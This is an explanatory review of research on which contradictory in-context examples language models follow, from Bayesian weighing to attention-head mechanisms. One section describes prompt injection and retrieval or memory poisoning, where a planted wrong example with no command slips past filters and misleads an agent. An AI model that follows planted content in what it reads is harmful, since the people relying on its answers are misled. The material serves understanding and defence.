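# Which Contradictory Examples in Its Context a Language Model Follows, and How Attackers Use This

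## What are in-context demonstrations, and how do they come to contradict each other?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which can be a character, a piece of a word or a whole word. In English, a token is about four characters, or three-quarters of a word, according to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*. As it writes, the model can draw on what training left in its weights (its internal numbers) and on the text in its context window, which holds a fixed maximum number of tokens. This text includes the developer's instructions, the user's question, any documents the system has added and the reply itself. In 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 had a window of 2,048 tokens, perhaps 1,500 words. Anthropic's developer guide *Context windows* gives 1 million tokens for the company's Claude Fable 5, which is enough room for a great many items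 that contradict each other.

In-context learning is when a model picks up a task or behaviour from examples in its input, with no change to its weights. Each example, or demonstration, shows a case and how it was handled, such as a question with its answer or a task with the steps taken. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) gave the model an instruction, a few demonstrations or both, and had it complete a new case by predicting the continuation. For example, after several English sentences paired with their French translations, the likely continuation of another English sentence is its translation. They called this few-shot learning and typically used 10 to 100 examples, as many as fit in the context window. They left open whether the model learns a new task on the spot or recognises one from its training. If examples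 mostly help the model recognise a task it already knows, a wrong one may do little harm, but a model that has to work out the task from the examples depends on every one.

### A running example

Suppose the input contains these nine lines and nothing else.

```
2 ◇ 3 = 5
4 ◇ 1 = 5
6 ◇ 2 = 8
3 ◇ 5 = 8
3 ◇ 4 = 12
7 ◇ 1 = 8
5 ◇ 4 = 9
8 ◇ 3 = 11
5 ◇ 2 =
```

The diamond means addition in seven of the sums but multiplication in the fifth. The last line is the query, and its answer is 7 under addition and 10 under multiplication.

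Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, ran tests of this form on four small open models. They write the demonstrations as pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ with $y_i = r^*(x_i)$, where $r^*$ is the correct rule, then replace the output at one position $p$ with $r'(x_p)$, the output of a different rule. They require that the model do no better than chance without examples, so that it depends on them; that correct examples clearly outnumber the corrupted one; and that each example stand on its own and count as much as any other. A second task meets the same conditions with invented vocabulary, in which "blimontar glemorax" might mean "red hat". In both tasks, a single corrupted example lowers accuracy, often by a lot.

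### Where the examples come from

Developers write many of the demonstrations in a model's context. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* recommends examples as one of the most reliable ways to steer format and tone, and advises wrapping them in tags so that the model can tell them from instructions. It also recommends varying the examples enough that the model does not pick up unintended patterns. Anthropic's *best practices for prompt engineering* adds that newer Claude models attend very closely to details in examples, so a mistake in a hand-written example has a fair chance of appearing in the output.

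Other systems choose examples separately for each query. In *Topic Coverage-based Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning* (2025), the system selects $K$ question-answer pairs, $d_1, \dots, d_K$, from a pool of $N$. The model then draws its answer from $p(\hat{y} \mid d_1, \dots, d_K, x)$, where $x$ is the new question. No person checks the selected examples before they are given to the model.

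The same selection step drives retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system searches a document store for each query and puts the top results into the model's input. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, gave the method its name. It runs as follows:

1. Ahead of time, the system splits its documents into chunks. Lewis and colleagues cut Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words each.
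2. An encoder, which is a neural network that turns text into a list of numbers, computes such a list for every chunk. The list is the chunk's embedding, and texts on similar matters tend to get similar embeddings.
3. When a query $x$ arrives, the system embeds it too and gives each chunk $z$ a similarity score. Lewis and colleagues used the inner product $\mathbf{d}(z)^\top \mathbf{q}(x)$: multiply the two lists number by number and add up the results. Cosine similarity, the usual alternative, compares only the directions of the two lists and ignores their lengths.
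4. The system keeps the $k$ highest-scoring chunks, which is why the step has the name top-k retrieval. In training, Lewis and colleagues set $k$ to 5 or 10.
5. It inserts those chunks into the input next to the query, and the model writes its answer.

Some systems match words instead of embeddings, or match both; *A Survey on Knowledge-Oriented Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) covers these sparse and hybrid variants. Lewis and colleagues' original model processed each chunk separately with the question, then combined the resulting probabilities. Most current systems put all $k$ chunks into one input, so when two chunks disagree, the model has to deal with both at once.

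The score in step 3 measures only closeness to the query. A passage that answers a question wrongly is about the same subject as one that answers it correctly, so both tend to score well. Retrieval therefore has no built-in tendency to separate contradictory passages and, if anything, brings them together.

Demonstrations can also come from tool outputs. An agent is a model that works through a task by calling tools, such as a search engine or a database, and acting on the results. Each result is added to the input for the next step, so the context window may contain a web page with a worked solution, or the log of an earlier run, alongside the developer's examples.

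Agents also keep their own records in agent memory, a store of past interactions or task records that they write to and retrieve from across sessions. *MemComposer* (2026) lists the contents of such stores as trajectories (step-by-step records of past tasks), insights drawn from them, workflows, and skills. Agents typically retrieve entries by embedding similarity, as in RAG. *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that retrieves whole past trajectories where a RAG system would retrieve documents. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studies three agents that store each task with what they did, and later retrieve the most similar entries as demonstrations. One agent answers questions about hospital records and retrieves four past tasks for every new one. Another is a driving agent that retrieves a single past task as its only demonstration.

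### What can conflict with what

Items in the same input conflict when they support incompatible answers, rules or procedures for the query. In the diamond sums, the examples conflict with each other, which Jiao and colleagues call an inter-context conflict.

If an ordinary plus sign replaces the diamond and all eight examples use it to mean multiplication, the examples agree with one another but clash with the model's prior, which is what training would lead it to answer or do before it reads the examples. A prior can persist despite contradictory examples. *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (Goworek and Dubossarsky, 2026) cites experiments from 2022 by Min and colleagues in which randomising the answers in the demonstrations often had little effect, apparently because the models relied on what they already knew about the labels and the format.

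Conflicts between examples often involve a prior too. *ECON* (Cheng, Chan and colleagues, 2024) gave models of that year pairs of passages that supported different answers to a question. The models were much more likely to rely on internal knowledge when they already had an answer of their own. An experiment that gives a model two contradictory passages about a well-known fact may therefore measure the prior as much as the effect of the passages. The diamond avoids this problem because no model starts with a fixed meaning for it.

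Examples can also contradict an explicit instruction. If "treat the diamond as addition" appears above eight examples in which the diamond means multiplication, the model can follow either the instruction or the examples. Camassa and Shiller (2026) tested 13 models on this kind of conflict in *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*. The user asks for one behaviour, such as answering "USA" to every question. The conversation also contains up to 50 earlier replies that the researchers wrote and attributed to the model, and these do something else, such as answering "EU". When the required answer was a fixed word or phrase, the models' average rates of following the instruction ranged from 1% to 99%.

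Sometimes a single contrary usage is enough to override an instruction about what a word means. Goworek and Dubossarsky told one model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, to interpret one word as if it were another. For example, "letter" means "mouse", and the model has to finish a sentence about a cat chasing something tiny and grey. Across 870 word pairs, the instruction raised the average probability of the redefined word from 0% to 59%. When the researchers added one ordinary sentence, such as "The mouse eats crumbs", between the instruction and the sentence to be finished, the normal word became the more likely completion again. Without the instruction, the added sentence changed almost nothing, so its effect came from contradicting the instruction. The experiment covered only one model of modest size and a list of 30 words, so it is unclear how far the result extends.

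Instructions can also contradict each other, without any examples. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 14 open-weight models on conflicting commands from operators, users, tool results and saved memory. The results are about which command a model obeys, so they are weak evidence about which example it imitates.

### Rules, facts and procedures

The diamond sums contradict each other about the rule that the diamond stands for. 5 ◇ 2 is not among the worked examples, so the model has to infer the rule and apply it to new numbers.

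Contradictory facts are a different problem. In one example from Cheng and colleagues, one passage dates the release of the song "Here Comes the Boom" to 1995 and another to May 2002. The model can copy either answer from the text. It may also have learned about the song in training, and the passages may contain cues such as an album title or a publisher's name. Cheng and colleagues also distinguish conflicts over the answer from conflicts over supporting details, which may not affect the answer.

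Procedures contradict each other in their steps. In a customer-service agent's memory, one record might show the agent checking the order date before issuing a refund, while another shows it issuing the refund immediately. Both customers may have received their money, so comparing outcomes would not reveal the conflict. But procedures often leave evidence of whether they worked, and *Memory as Belief* (2026) uses this evidence in the prompt that turns its system's past attempts into reusable advice. Each attempt has a success or failure label, which a bare sentence about a release date lacks, and the prompt includes an instruction to trust the successful attempts when attempts conflict.

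These differences limit how widely a finding applies. Jiao and colleagues argue that results on text classification and question answering do not translate directly to rule inference, because in those tasks the model already knows enough to do well without examples. The form of the answer also seems to matter. Camassa and Shiller tested their conflict between instruction and example both with a fixed word or phrase as the required answer and with full responses, such as translations or code. Llama 3.3 70B followed the instruction 99% of the time with fixed phrases and 70% with full responses, while Qwen3 235B followed it 1% and 32% of the time. If changing only the type of output can move two models in opposite directions, then a result about contradictory release dates is a poor basis for predicting what a model will do with contradictory sums, and a worse one for predicting how an agent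 will handle contradictory refund records.

### Examples that contain no command

In a prompt injection attack, someone plants instructions in material that a model processes as data, such as a web page or an email, so that the model carries them out. This works because models can treat contextual information as instructions even when nobody meant it to have that authority, as Goworek and Dubossarsky write, citing 2023 work by Greshake and colleagues.

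Poisoning means planting content in a store so that the system later retrieves it and behaves differently. The planted content can be an injected command, but it can also be an example. The line 3 ◇ 4 = 12 contains no instruction to multiply, yet it does damage because the model imitates examples. A filter that looks for commands in retrieved text will miss it, and a person skimming the store will take it for another ordinary sum.

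Xiong and colleagues found that agents imitate stored examples even when there is no attacker. The more closely a new task resembled a retrieved one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output, whether or not the stored output was right. The hospital-records agent answered 38.9% of questions correctly when only verified answers went into its memory. When every answer went in, accuracy fell to 13.0%, below the 16.9% it achieved with only its original 100 records. The bad records were the agent's own earlier mistakes and contained no instructions.

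### Conflicts that nobody planted

Most contradictions in a store probably arise without an attacker. The survey *Conflicts in Texts* (Liu and Roth, 2025) traces conflicting information to the web, where sources differ in facts and viewpoints; to human annotators, who make mistakes and disagree; and to models, whose false statements end up in other people's inputs. A mislabelled training case that a developer pastes into a prompt is the real-life counterpart of 3 ◇ 4 = 12.

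An agent can produce such errors by itself. When it gets a task wrong and stores the attempt, it can later retrieve that attempt for a similar task, repeat the mistake, and store the new attempt as well. Xiong and colleagues call this error propagation.

Some conflicts are only apparent. Cheng and colleagues had people check a sample of their automatically generated passage pairs, and the main source of faulty labels was ambiguous questions. For example, "Who was the president of the United States?" has many correct answers, depending on the date.

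Demonstrations can also stop being correct when the rules change. *Lifelong Learning of Large Language Model based Agents* (2025), a survey, warns that outdated demonstrations in a prompt can greatly harm an agent's performance, and these are hard to spot because they were correct when written. Suppose a shop shortens its refund period from thirty days to fourteen. Its agent's memory holds seven refunds approved in the fourth week after purchase, all correct under the old rule, and one refusal from last Tuesday. The agent should follow the refusal, even though the other seven records contradict it. But the records would be worded the same way if a clerk had made a mistake on Tuesday or an attacker had written the last one. A date on each record, together with the date of the policy change, would settle whether the rule had changed.

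## How should a learner weigh contradictory examples, and do models do so?

Probability theory has a standard way of weighing contradictory evidence, and it works on the diamond sums. Suppose the diamond can mean only addition or multiplication. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(\text{add} \mid \text{examples})}{P(\text{mult} \mid \text{examples})} = \frac{P(\text{add})}{P(\text{mult})} \times \frac{P(\text{examples} \mid \text{add})}{P(\text{examples} \mid \text{mult})}$$

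The left-hand side is the posterior odds, or how strongly the learner should favour addition after reading the examples. The learner calculates this by multiplying the prior odds, held beforehand, by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the examples are under addition than under multiplication.

### Seven sums against one

Neither rule produces all eight worked lines, so the learner has to allow for mistakes. Say that each line, independently of the others, has a probability $e$ of showing the other rule's answer. If the diamond means addition, seven lines are correct, each with probability $1-e$, and 3 ◇ 4 = 12 is a mistake with probability $e$. If it means multiplication, seven lines are mistakes and one is correct. With equal priors, the odds for addition are

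$$\frac{(1-e)^7\,e}{e^7\,(1-e)} = \left(\frac{1-e}{e}\right)^6$$

The contrary line cancels one of the seven and leaves a net majority of six. At $e = 0.1$ the odds are $9^6$, or 531,441 to 1. At $e = 0.4$ they are about 11 to 1, and at $e = 0.5$ the examples provide no evidence either way. So to decide how confident to be, the learner needs some idea of how often examples are wrong, as well as a count of them.

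A language model predicts the next line, which may itself break the rule. If four lines in ten are wrong, the next one has a four in ten chance of being wrong too. At $e = 0.4$, an ideal predictor gives addition a 92% probability of being the rule but gives the answer 7 a probability of only 58%. If it samples its answer from those probabilities, it will often write 10 even when it has inferred the rule correctly.

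A strong prior changes the result. In the plus-sign version of the sums, where all eight lines show multiplication, suppose the learner starts with odds of a million to one in favour of addition. At $e = 0.1$ the examples favour multiplication by $9^8$, or about 43 million to one, so the learner should switch. At $e = 0.4$ they favour it by only about 26 to 1, so the learner should keep adding.

### When the latest example deserves more weight

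A product doesn't depend on the order of its factors, so moving 3 ◇ 4 = 12 to the end of the list should change nothing. Statisticians call data exchangeable when their order carries no information. The refund records are not exchangeable, because the shop can change its policy.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the policy flips before each new customer, and a 10% chance that any given record is a mistake. After seven approvals and then one refusal, Bayes' rule favours refusing the next customer by only about 1.1 to 1, because a change of policy and a clerk's mistake are about equally likely to explain the refusal. If the chance of a change is only 1%, it favours approving the next customer by about 9 to 1.

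A cruder method is to discount old examples. The latest one counts as 1, the one before it as 1/2, the one before that as 1/4, and so on. The seven approvals then add up to 127/128, or about 0.992, so the single refusal narrowly outweighs them. Even a thousand earlier approvals would not outweigh it, because the halved weights never add up to 1. In the diamond list, the contrary line comes fifth and three later lines support addition, so the same discount leaves addition ahead by about 46 to 1 at $e = 0.1$. Recency weighting makes sense for records that go out of date but is a mistake for a shuffled list.

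The odds of 531,441 to 1 also depend on the lines being wrong independently. If one person wrote all seven addition sums from a single reading of the diamond's definition, the sums are right or wrong together, and a learner who knows this should count them as one piece of evidence. At $e = 0.1$, they then favour addition by 9 to 1, the contrary line favours multiplication by 9 to 1, and the combined odds are even. If the seven sums came from three people who each read the definition separately, the odds would be 81 to 1 for addition. Pasting in a hundred copies of one sum adds no evidence, because the copies would match the original whichever rule is true.

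### Could next-word prediction amount to this?

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, argued that a model can end up doing this kind of inference without anyone training it to. A document tends to keep to one pattern, which they call its latent concept. Wikipedia biographies, for instance, tend to go from a name to a nationality to an occupation. To predict the next word well, a model has to work out which concept it is reading. When a prompt lists Einstein as German and Gandhi as Indian and then breaks off after "Marie Curie was", the same skill produces "Polish". The prediction for an answer $y$ is an average over concepts $\theta$, each weighted by its posterior probability:

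$$p(y \mid \text{prompt}) = \int p(y \mid \theta, \text{prompt})\; p(\theta \mid \text{prompt})\, d\theta$$

With $n$ examples, the weight of a wrong concept relative to the right one is multiplied by $\exp(n\,r_n)$, where $r_n$ is the average log-likelihood ratio per example. Xie and colleagues prove that $r_n$ settles below zero, so the relative weight of wrong concepts shrinks toward zero, as long as the signal distinguishing the concepts exceeds the noise from joining unrelated examples. Ordinary documents rarely join unrelated examples in this way.

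The proof assumes that the model has learned its training distribution perfectly and that all the examples share one concept that the model learned. Contradictory examples break the second assumption, unless the concept is something like "addition with occasional mistakes". The researchers also trained small networks on 1,000 artificial documents generated from five concepts. The networks improved with more examples but failed on concepts absent from training.

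In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, from scratch on three toy problems and found that they closely matched Bayesian prediction. One problem was to guess the mix of coloured balls in an urn. Depending on how varied the training tasks were and how long training lasted, a network behaved like one of two ideal learners. Both learners apply Bayes' rule, but the first one's prior covers only the urns seen in training, while the second one's covers every urn that could have come up.

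### The dispute over whether labels matter

A model trained on the web has priors that nobody chose, which makes it harder to test. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022), mentioned earlier, even cast doubt on whether such models used the answers in their demonstrations. The researchers tested six models, including GPT-3, on tasks such as sentiment analysis, with 16 examples for each task. Performance was only 0 to 5 percentage points lower with random labels than with correct ones. The demonstrations still helped, apparently because they showed the possible labels, the kind of input and the answer format. Min and colleagues concluded that the models mostly did not learn the link between input and label from the examples.

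A Bayesian learner might do much the same. In a task with two labels, random labelling makes about half the examples contradict the other half. The evidence about the mapping from inputs to labels roughly cancels out, so the learner relies on its prior, which is usually right for sentiment. This explains less well why some models kept nearly all their gains when every label was wrong, unless their prior was very strong.

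Yoo and colleagues (2022) soon disputed how general the result was. In *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, they fitted a straight line to accuracy against the percentage of correct labels for each of 17 classification datasets. On average, accuracy fell by 0.309 points for each percentage point of labels corrupted, so corrupting all of them would lower it by about 31 points. The slopes ranged from slightly negative to 0.815, the latter on a hate-speech dataset. Many of the tasks with flat slopes were ones the models could barely do even with correct labels, so accuracy had little room to fall.

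In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) reversed the labels instead of scrambling them, so that glowing reviews were labeled "negative". The examples then agree with each other and contradict only the prior, so a model that follows them should score well below 50% against the true labels. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, and that of Google's PaLM fell to 31%. Small models' accuracy barely changed, and that of the original GPT-3 models fell only to chance. Larger models presumably have stronger priors, so to follow the reversed labels they must also give more weight to each example. Versions of PaLM with instruction tuning (extra training on tasks phrased as instructions) never fell below chance.

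The evidence has mostly gone against the claim that labels hardly matter. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, repeated the random-label test but measured both accuracy and the probabilities that models gave to the correct labels. When correct labels let a model do better than guessing, random labels nearly always made it do worse. They suggest that Min and colleagues missed this because they relied on accuracy, which is a blunt measure, used too few examples (16), and tested only one model with more than 20 billion parameters. In another test, models learned to tell which of two of the researchers had written a private message, which they could not have known from training.

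Kossen and colleagues also found that when labels contradicted what a model had learned in training, its performance levelled off before it fully adopted the new mapping, and no prompt they tried fixed this. A Bayesian learner that gives the new mapping any chance should eventually adopt it fully. When the labelling rule changed partway through the context, they found that examples near the query had more influence.

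Small models may still be unable to reverse a familiar label. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that with inverted labels, 51.6% of predictions on one film-review dataset and 52.6% on another matched the demonstrated label, which is about chance when there are two possible labels. The paper puts more emphasis on a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero, but that rate has to be zero because it counts predictions that match both the true label and the inverted one, which are never the same. The finding is much like the one for the original GPT-3, where the examples disrupted the prior without replacing it.

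### How many examples does it take to tip a model?

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, turned the Bayesian account into a formula with numbers that can be fitted to a real model. Suppose $N$ examples all show the same unfamiliar behaviour. The log odds that the model adopts it are

$$\log \text{odds} = b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

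Here $b$ is the log of the prior odds, negative if the model starts out disinclined, and $\gamma$ is the strength of the evidence. For an ideal learner with independent examples, the evidence would grow in proportion to $N$. The exponent $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, slows this growth to match earlier findings on how models' predictions improve with longer contexts. Wurgaft and colleagues used the same adjustment for their toy networks.

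To turn log odds into a probability, apply the sigmoid function $1/(1+e^{-x})$, where $e$ is now the usual constant 2.718. Plotted against $N^{1-\alpha}$, the result is an S-shaped curve: the examples have little effect at first, then behaviour changes quickly, then it levels off. The probability reaches one half at the tipping point

$$N^* = \left(\frac{-b}{\gamma}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

With the made-up values $b = -6$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the tipping point is $6^2 = 36$ examples. The probability of the new behaviour is 0.2% with no examples, 5% after nine, 27% after 25, 73% after 49 and 95% after 81. With no discount ($\alpha = 0$), six examples would be enough to reach one half. Halving the model's prior against the new behaviour to $b = -3$ cuts the tipping point to nine examples, so a modest difference in priors can greatly change how many examples are needed.

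Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula mainly on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. The context held up to 128 questions of the form "is this something you would say?", each answered as a particular persona would. The five personas included psychopathic, Machiavellian and narcissistic ones. The researchers also used activation steering, which pushes a model's internal state towards or away from the persona, and which the formula treats as a change in $b$. They fitted the curve to results at some steering strengths and used it to predict results at the others. The correlation between predicted and actual probabilities averaged 0.98 over the five personas. It was 0.96 on a task that rotated the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative", where the model needed many more examples to switch. The correlation was also 0.98 for Llama-3.1-70B, which took on a persona after only a few examples.

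These correlations are weaker evidence for the formula than they seem, because most of the curves climb from near zero to near one, and almost any S-shaped formula would correlate well with them. The held-out data covered new steering strengths but the same tasks and numbers of examples, so the test does not show that the formula can predict results for longer contexts or new tasks. The researchers also fitted the formula to averages over 100 randomly drawn contexts, which hides any effect of a particular example or ordering.

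A bigger problem for conflicts is that, in every test, all the examples in a context agreed with each other. The formula can be extended to conflicting examples because its derivation counts how many labels disagree with each hypothesis. With $N_A$ examples for one rule and $N_B$ for the other, the evidence term becomes $\gamma N^{-\alpha}(N_A - N_B)$. With no prior and the same made-up values, the diamond sums then give odds of about 8 to 1 for addition. This is an extrapolation, and it gives every example equal weight regardless of position. The harm that one corrupted example did in Jiao and colleagues' tests is a reason to doubt it.

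### Does order give the game away?

A Bayesian learner has to ignore the order of exchangeable data, but order affects language models' predictions. Even the four-layer transformer that Xie and colleagues trained on artificial documents showed accuracy differences of 10 to 40% between orderings of the same four examples.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a related requirement called the martingale property. Show a model 50 tosses of a biased coin and ask it for the chance of heads on toss 51. Then have it make up the next several tosses itself and ask again. Invented tosses contain no new information about the coin, so averaged over many runs the answer should stay the same:

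$$p(Z_{n+1} = z \mid Z_{1:n}) = p(Z_{n+k} = z \mid Z_{1:n})$$

where $Z_{1:n}$ are the observed tosses and $k$ is any number of steps ahead. When the models made up half as many tosses as they had seen, most of them passed, though GPT-4 often failed. When they made up twice as many, their predictions drifted more often. All but one of the models also failed a version with bell-curve data, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed one about patients' symptoms. Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian. They deliberately kept to small artificial datasets, and the drift on long runs may partly come from small errors that accumulate as a model reads its own output.

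Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not in Realization*, accept that order effects rule out exact Bayesian inference but ask how far models depart from it. They measured how much worse a model predicts the next symbol than an ideal Bayesian learner would. After 256 random zeros and ones, Qwen2.5-7B was worse by 0.020 bits, compared with the one bit needed to record a fair coin toss. This is probably the closest any of these tests comes to weighing mixed evidence, since zeros and ones pull the prediction in opposite directions. On multiple-choice exam questions with eight demonstrations, shuffling the demonstrations changed the probability of the correct answer by about 1.6 percentage points on average. Most of the questions the model got wrong after averaging over 16 orders were ones it got wrong in every order.

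Order mattered more when the shuffled items were passages of evidence for a question, a setup closer to RAG. Averaging over different orders improved Qwen2.5-7B's predictions by 0.104 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits), roughly ten times the improvement for Llama-3.1-8B. So how much order worsens predictions depends heavily on the model and the task, and an effect that is small on average can still be large in the few prompts where the evidence is close to balanced.

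Chlon and colleagues trace the order effects to positional encoding, the signal that gives a transformer each token's position. Small transformers they trained without it made the same predictions in every order. When they reset the positions inside Qwen2.5-7B so that every demonstration started at the same one, the effect of order on a symbol-prediction task fell by a factor of about 21. But on a task where the first demonstration was the relevant one, the same change raised the model's average loss, a measure of prediction error, from 0.12 to 0.66. A system that removes order effects in this way could no longer distinguish last Tuesday's refusal from the older approvals.

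Another objection is that copying could produce the same curves without any inference. Some attention heads, the components that move information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what came after it. More examples give these heads more to copy. Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, tried to separate the two explanations by giving Llama-3.1-8B mixed evidence. They arranged 16 words in a grid and in a ring, generated long random walks from neighbour to neighbour, and interleaved stretches of the grid and ring walks. In one version both layouts used the same words, so which words could follow a given word depended on the layout.

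When the walks were mixed half and half, the model's internal activations contained both layouts in separate directions. Kowalyshyn and colleagues argue that pure copying would have blended them. Transplanting activations from a grid prompt into a ring prompt also shifted the predictions almost completely to the grid. They conclude that the model infers structure and copies in parallel. They also fitted a version of the belief-dynamics formula in which more complicated layouts start with a lower prior. The model did need more context for the grid, which has more connections than the ring, but with only two layouts to compare, any other reason for the ring to be easier would fit just as well.

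## What happens inside a model when one example contradicts the rest?

Seven addition sums ought to easily outweigh one multiplication sum, unless mistakes are very common. Jiao and colleagues measured how far four small models fall short of this. Their version of the diamond sums uses a question mark for addition, subtraction or multiplication, and the model has to infer the operation from four, six or eight examples, then solve a new sum. In their invented-word task, the examples might translate "zandolex vundelka" as purple sheep and "zandolex plintovar" as purple scarf, and the model has to name the colour of another "zandolex" thing. The models were Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, where the number before "B" is the number of parameters, or weights, in billions.

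The researchers paired every corrupted run with a clean run that had the same query and the same examples, except for the one they changed. They tested the change at every position in the list. With four examples, this made 720 comparisons for the sums and 1,200 for the invented words.

With eight clean examples, the models solved 75% to 100% of the sums. Without examples they solved 32% to 42%, close to the one in three expected from guessing the operator. One corrupted example lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on average across all cases, and by 58 in the worst case. Accuracy fell even when the corrupted example appeared alongside seven correct ones.

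Among sums that a model solved with clean examples but missed after the change, 81% of Qwen3-4B's wrong answers and 71% of Llama-3.2-3B's were what the corrupted operator would give. If the odd example had only confused the models, they should have picked the remaining operator about as often. Random sampling can't explain this either, because the models wrote the most probable token at every step. An ideal predictor choosing tokens this way would have followed the majority every time.

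### How an example reaches the answer

A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token in its input and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer adds something to every list, and the running total is called the residual stream. Attention heads add information from earlier tokens, while feed-forward blocks, or MLPs, work on each token's list separately. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final list by the unembedding matrix to get a score (a logit) for every token in its vocabulary, then converts these scores into probabilities. Only attention heads move information between tokens, so the multiplication sum can affect the answer only through them.

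The best-known account of how they do it comes from Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. Induction heads are the pattern-copying heads mentioned earlier. The copying takes two heads in different layers:

1. A head in an earlier layer adds to each token some information about the token just before it.
2. The induction head, in a later layer, uses this to find tokens that came after an earlier copy of the current token. It attends to them and raises their logits.

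Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads produce most in-context learning. When they removed these heads from small models, in-context learning got much worse. Their evidence for large models was mainly correlational. For example, induction heads form early in training, at the same time as in-context learning suddenly improves. They also measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, which is not the same as learning a task from a few examples.

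A model can't solve the diamond sums by copying an answer from the examples. The example most like the query 5 ◇ 2 is 5 ◇ 4 = 9, but the correct answer is 7. None of the eight examples has 7 as its answer, so the attention heads have to pass along a rule rather than a token.

Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, found attention heads that seem to detect this kind of contradiction and adjust the model's answer to fit the examples. They gave Google's Gemma-2 9B sums such as 1+1=3 and 2+2=5, where the hidden rule is to add one to the true sum. At each equals sign, the early layers compute the ordinary answer. When a different number follows, one group of heads encodes the discrepancy at that number's position. At the final equals sign, another group retrieves this information and writes "+1" into the residual stream, with each head contributing a different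 part of it.

With 16 examples, Gemma got 86% of these sums right. Ye and colleagues then replaced the outputs of six heads in the retrieving group with the same heads' outputs on ordinary sums. Accuracy fell to zero, and the model did ordinary addition perfectly instead. Replacing six random heads changed very little. This is unusually clear evidence for how a rule gets from the examples to the answer. But all the examples agreed, so the experiment doesn't show what the retrieving heads do when examples disagree.

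In most few-shot tasks, attention heads that carry the rule probably matter more than heads that copy literally. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared induction heads, which do the copying, with function vector heads, whose outputs contain a compact representation of the task, in 12 models of up to 7 billion parameters. Removing function vector heads reduced few-shot accuracy much more, especially in the larger models. In models with over a billion parameters, removing induction heads that were not also strong function vector heads had about as little effect as removing random heads. Some function vector heads acted as induction heads early in training, which may be why previous work attributed few-shot learning to copying.

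### The earlier account: heads that copy wrong labels

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, looked for the heads that make models imitate false examples. They used 14 classification datasets and 11 open models, and swapped the labels consistently, so that every positive review might be "negative". To follow the answer as it formed, they used the logit lens, which applies the model's final conversion to the numbers at an intermediate layer:

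$$p_\ell = \text{softmax}(W \cdot \text{LayerNorm}(h_\ell))$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$, LayerNorm rescales it, $W$ is the unembedding matrix, and softmax turns logits into probabilities. The result is what the model would predict if the remaining layers were skipped.

In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, correct and false examples led to similar accuracy up to about layer 13. After that, the two diverged sharply, and accuracy with false examples fell over the later layers. On all but one of the datasets, stopping at layer 16 with false examples gave better answers than running the whole model. This late drop in accuracy has been called overthinking. Zeroing the attention heads after layer 16 raised average accuracy with false examples from 37% to 48%, about as much as zeroing the late layers entirely. Zeroing only the late MLPs had almost no effect.

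They named the suspected culprits false induction heads. Such a head attends to the labels of earlier examples, specifically those in the same class as the query, and makes those labels more likely. To find candidates, they scored each head by

$$\text{PM} = \sum_{\text{same class}} \text{Att}(x, y_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{L-1} \sum_{\text{other classes}} \text{Att}(x, y_i)$$

where $\text{Att}(x, y_i)$ is the attention from the query to the label of example $i$, and $L$ is the number of labels. They picked GPT-J's five highest-scoring heads on a toy task, sorting words such as "beet" into plants, sports and animals, and set their outputs to zero. Averaged over the 14 real datasets, this closed 38.9% of the gap in accuracy between correct and false examples.

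In that test, the false examples all agreed with one another and contradicted only the prior. Halawi and colleagues also ran a version closer to the diamond sums, with half of the labels right and half wrong. Removing the same five heads then closed 15% of the gap on average, whereas removing five random heads widened it by 16.5%. The effect of removing the label-copying heads varied widely by dataset, closing 66% of the gap on a dataset of poems but widening it by 20% on SICK, which tests whether one sentence follows from another. So these heads seem to matter when examples disagree among themselves, but they explain less of what happens than when the examples agree.

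Overthinking also depends on the prior. Stopping early helps only if the early layers already contain a good answer, as they do for a film review. When the researchers replaced the labels "positive" and "negative" with "A" and "B" on one dataset, stopping early no longer beat chance. In the diamond sums, the early layers contain no better answer to recover.

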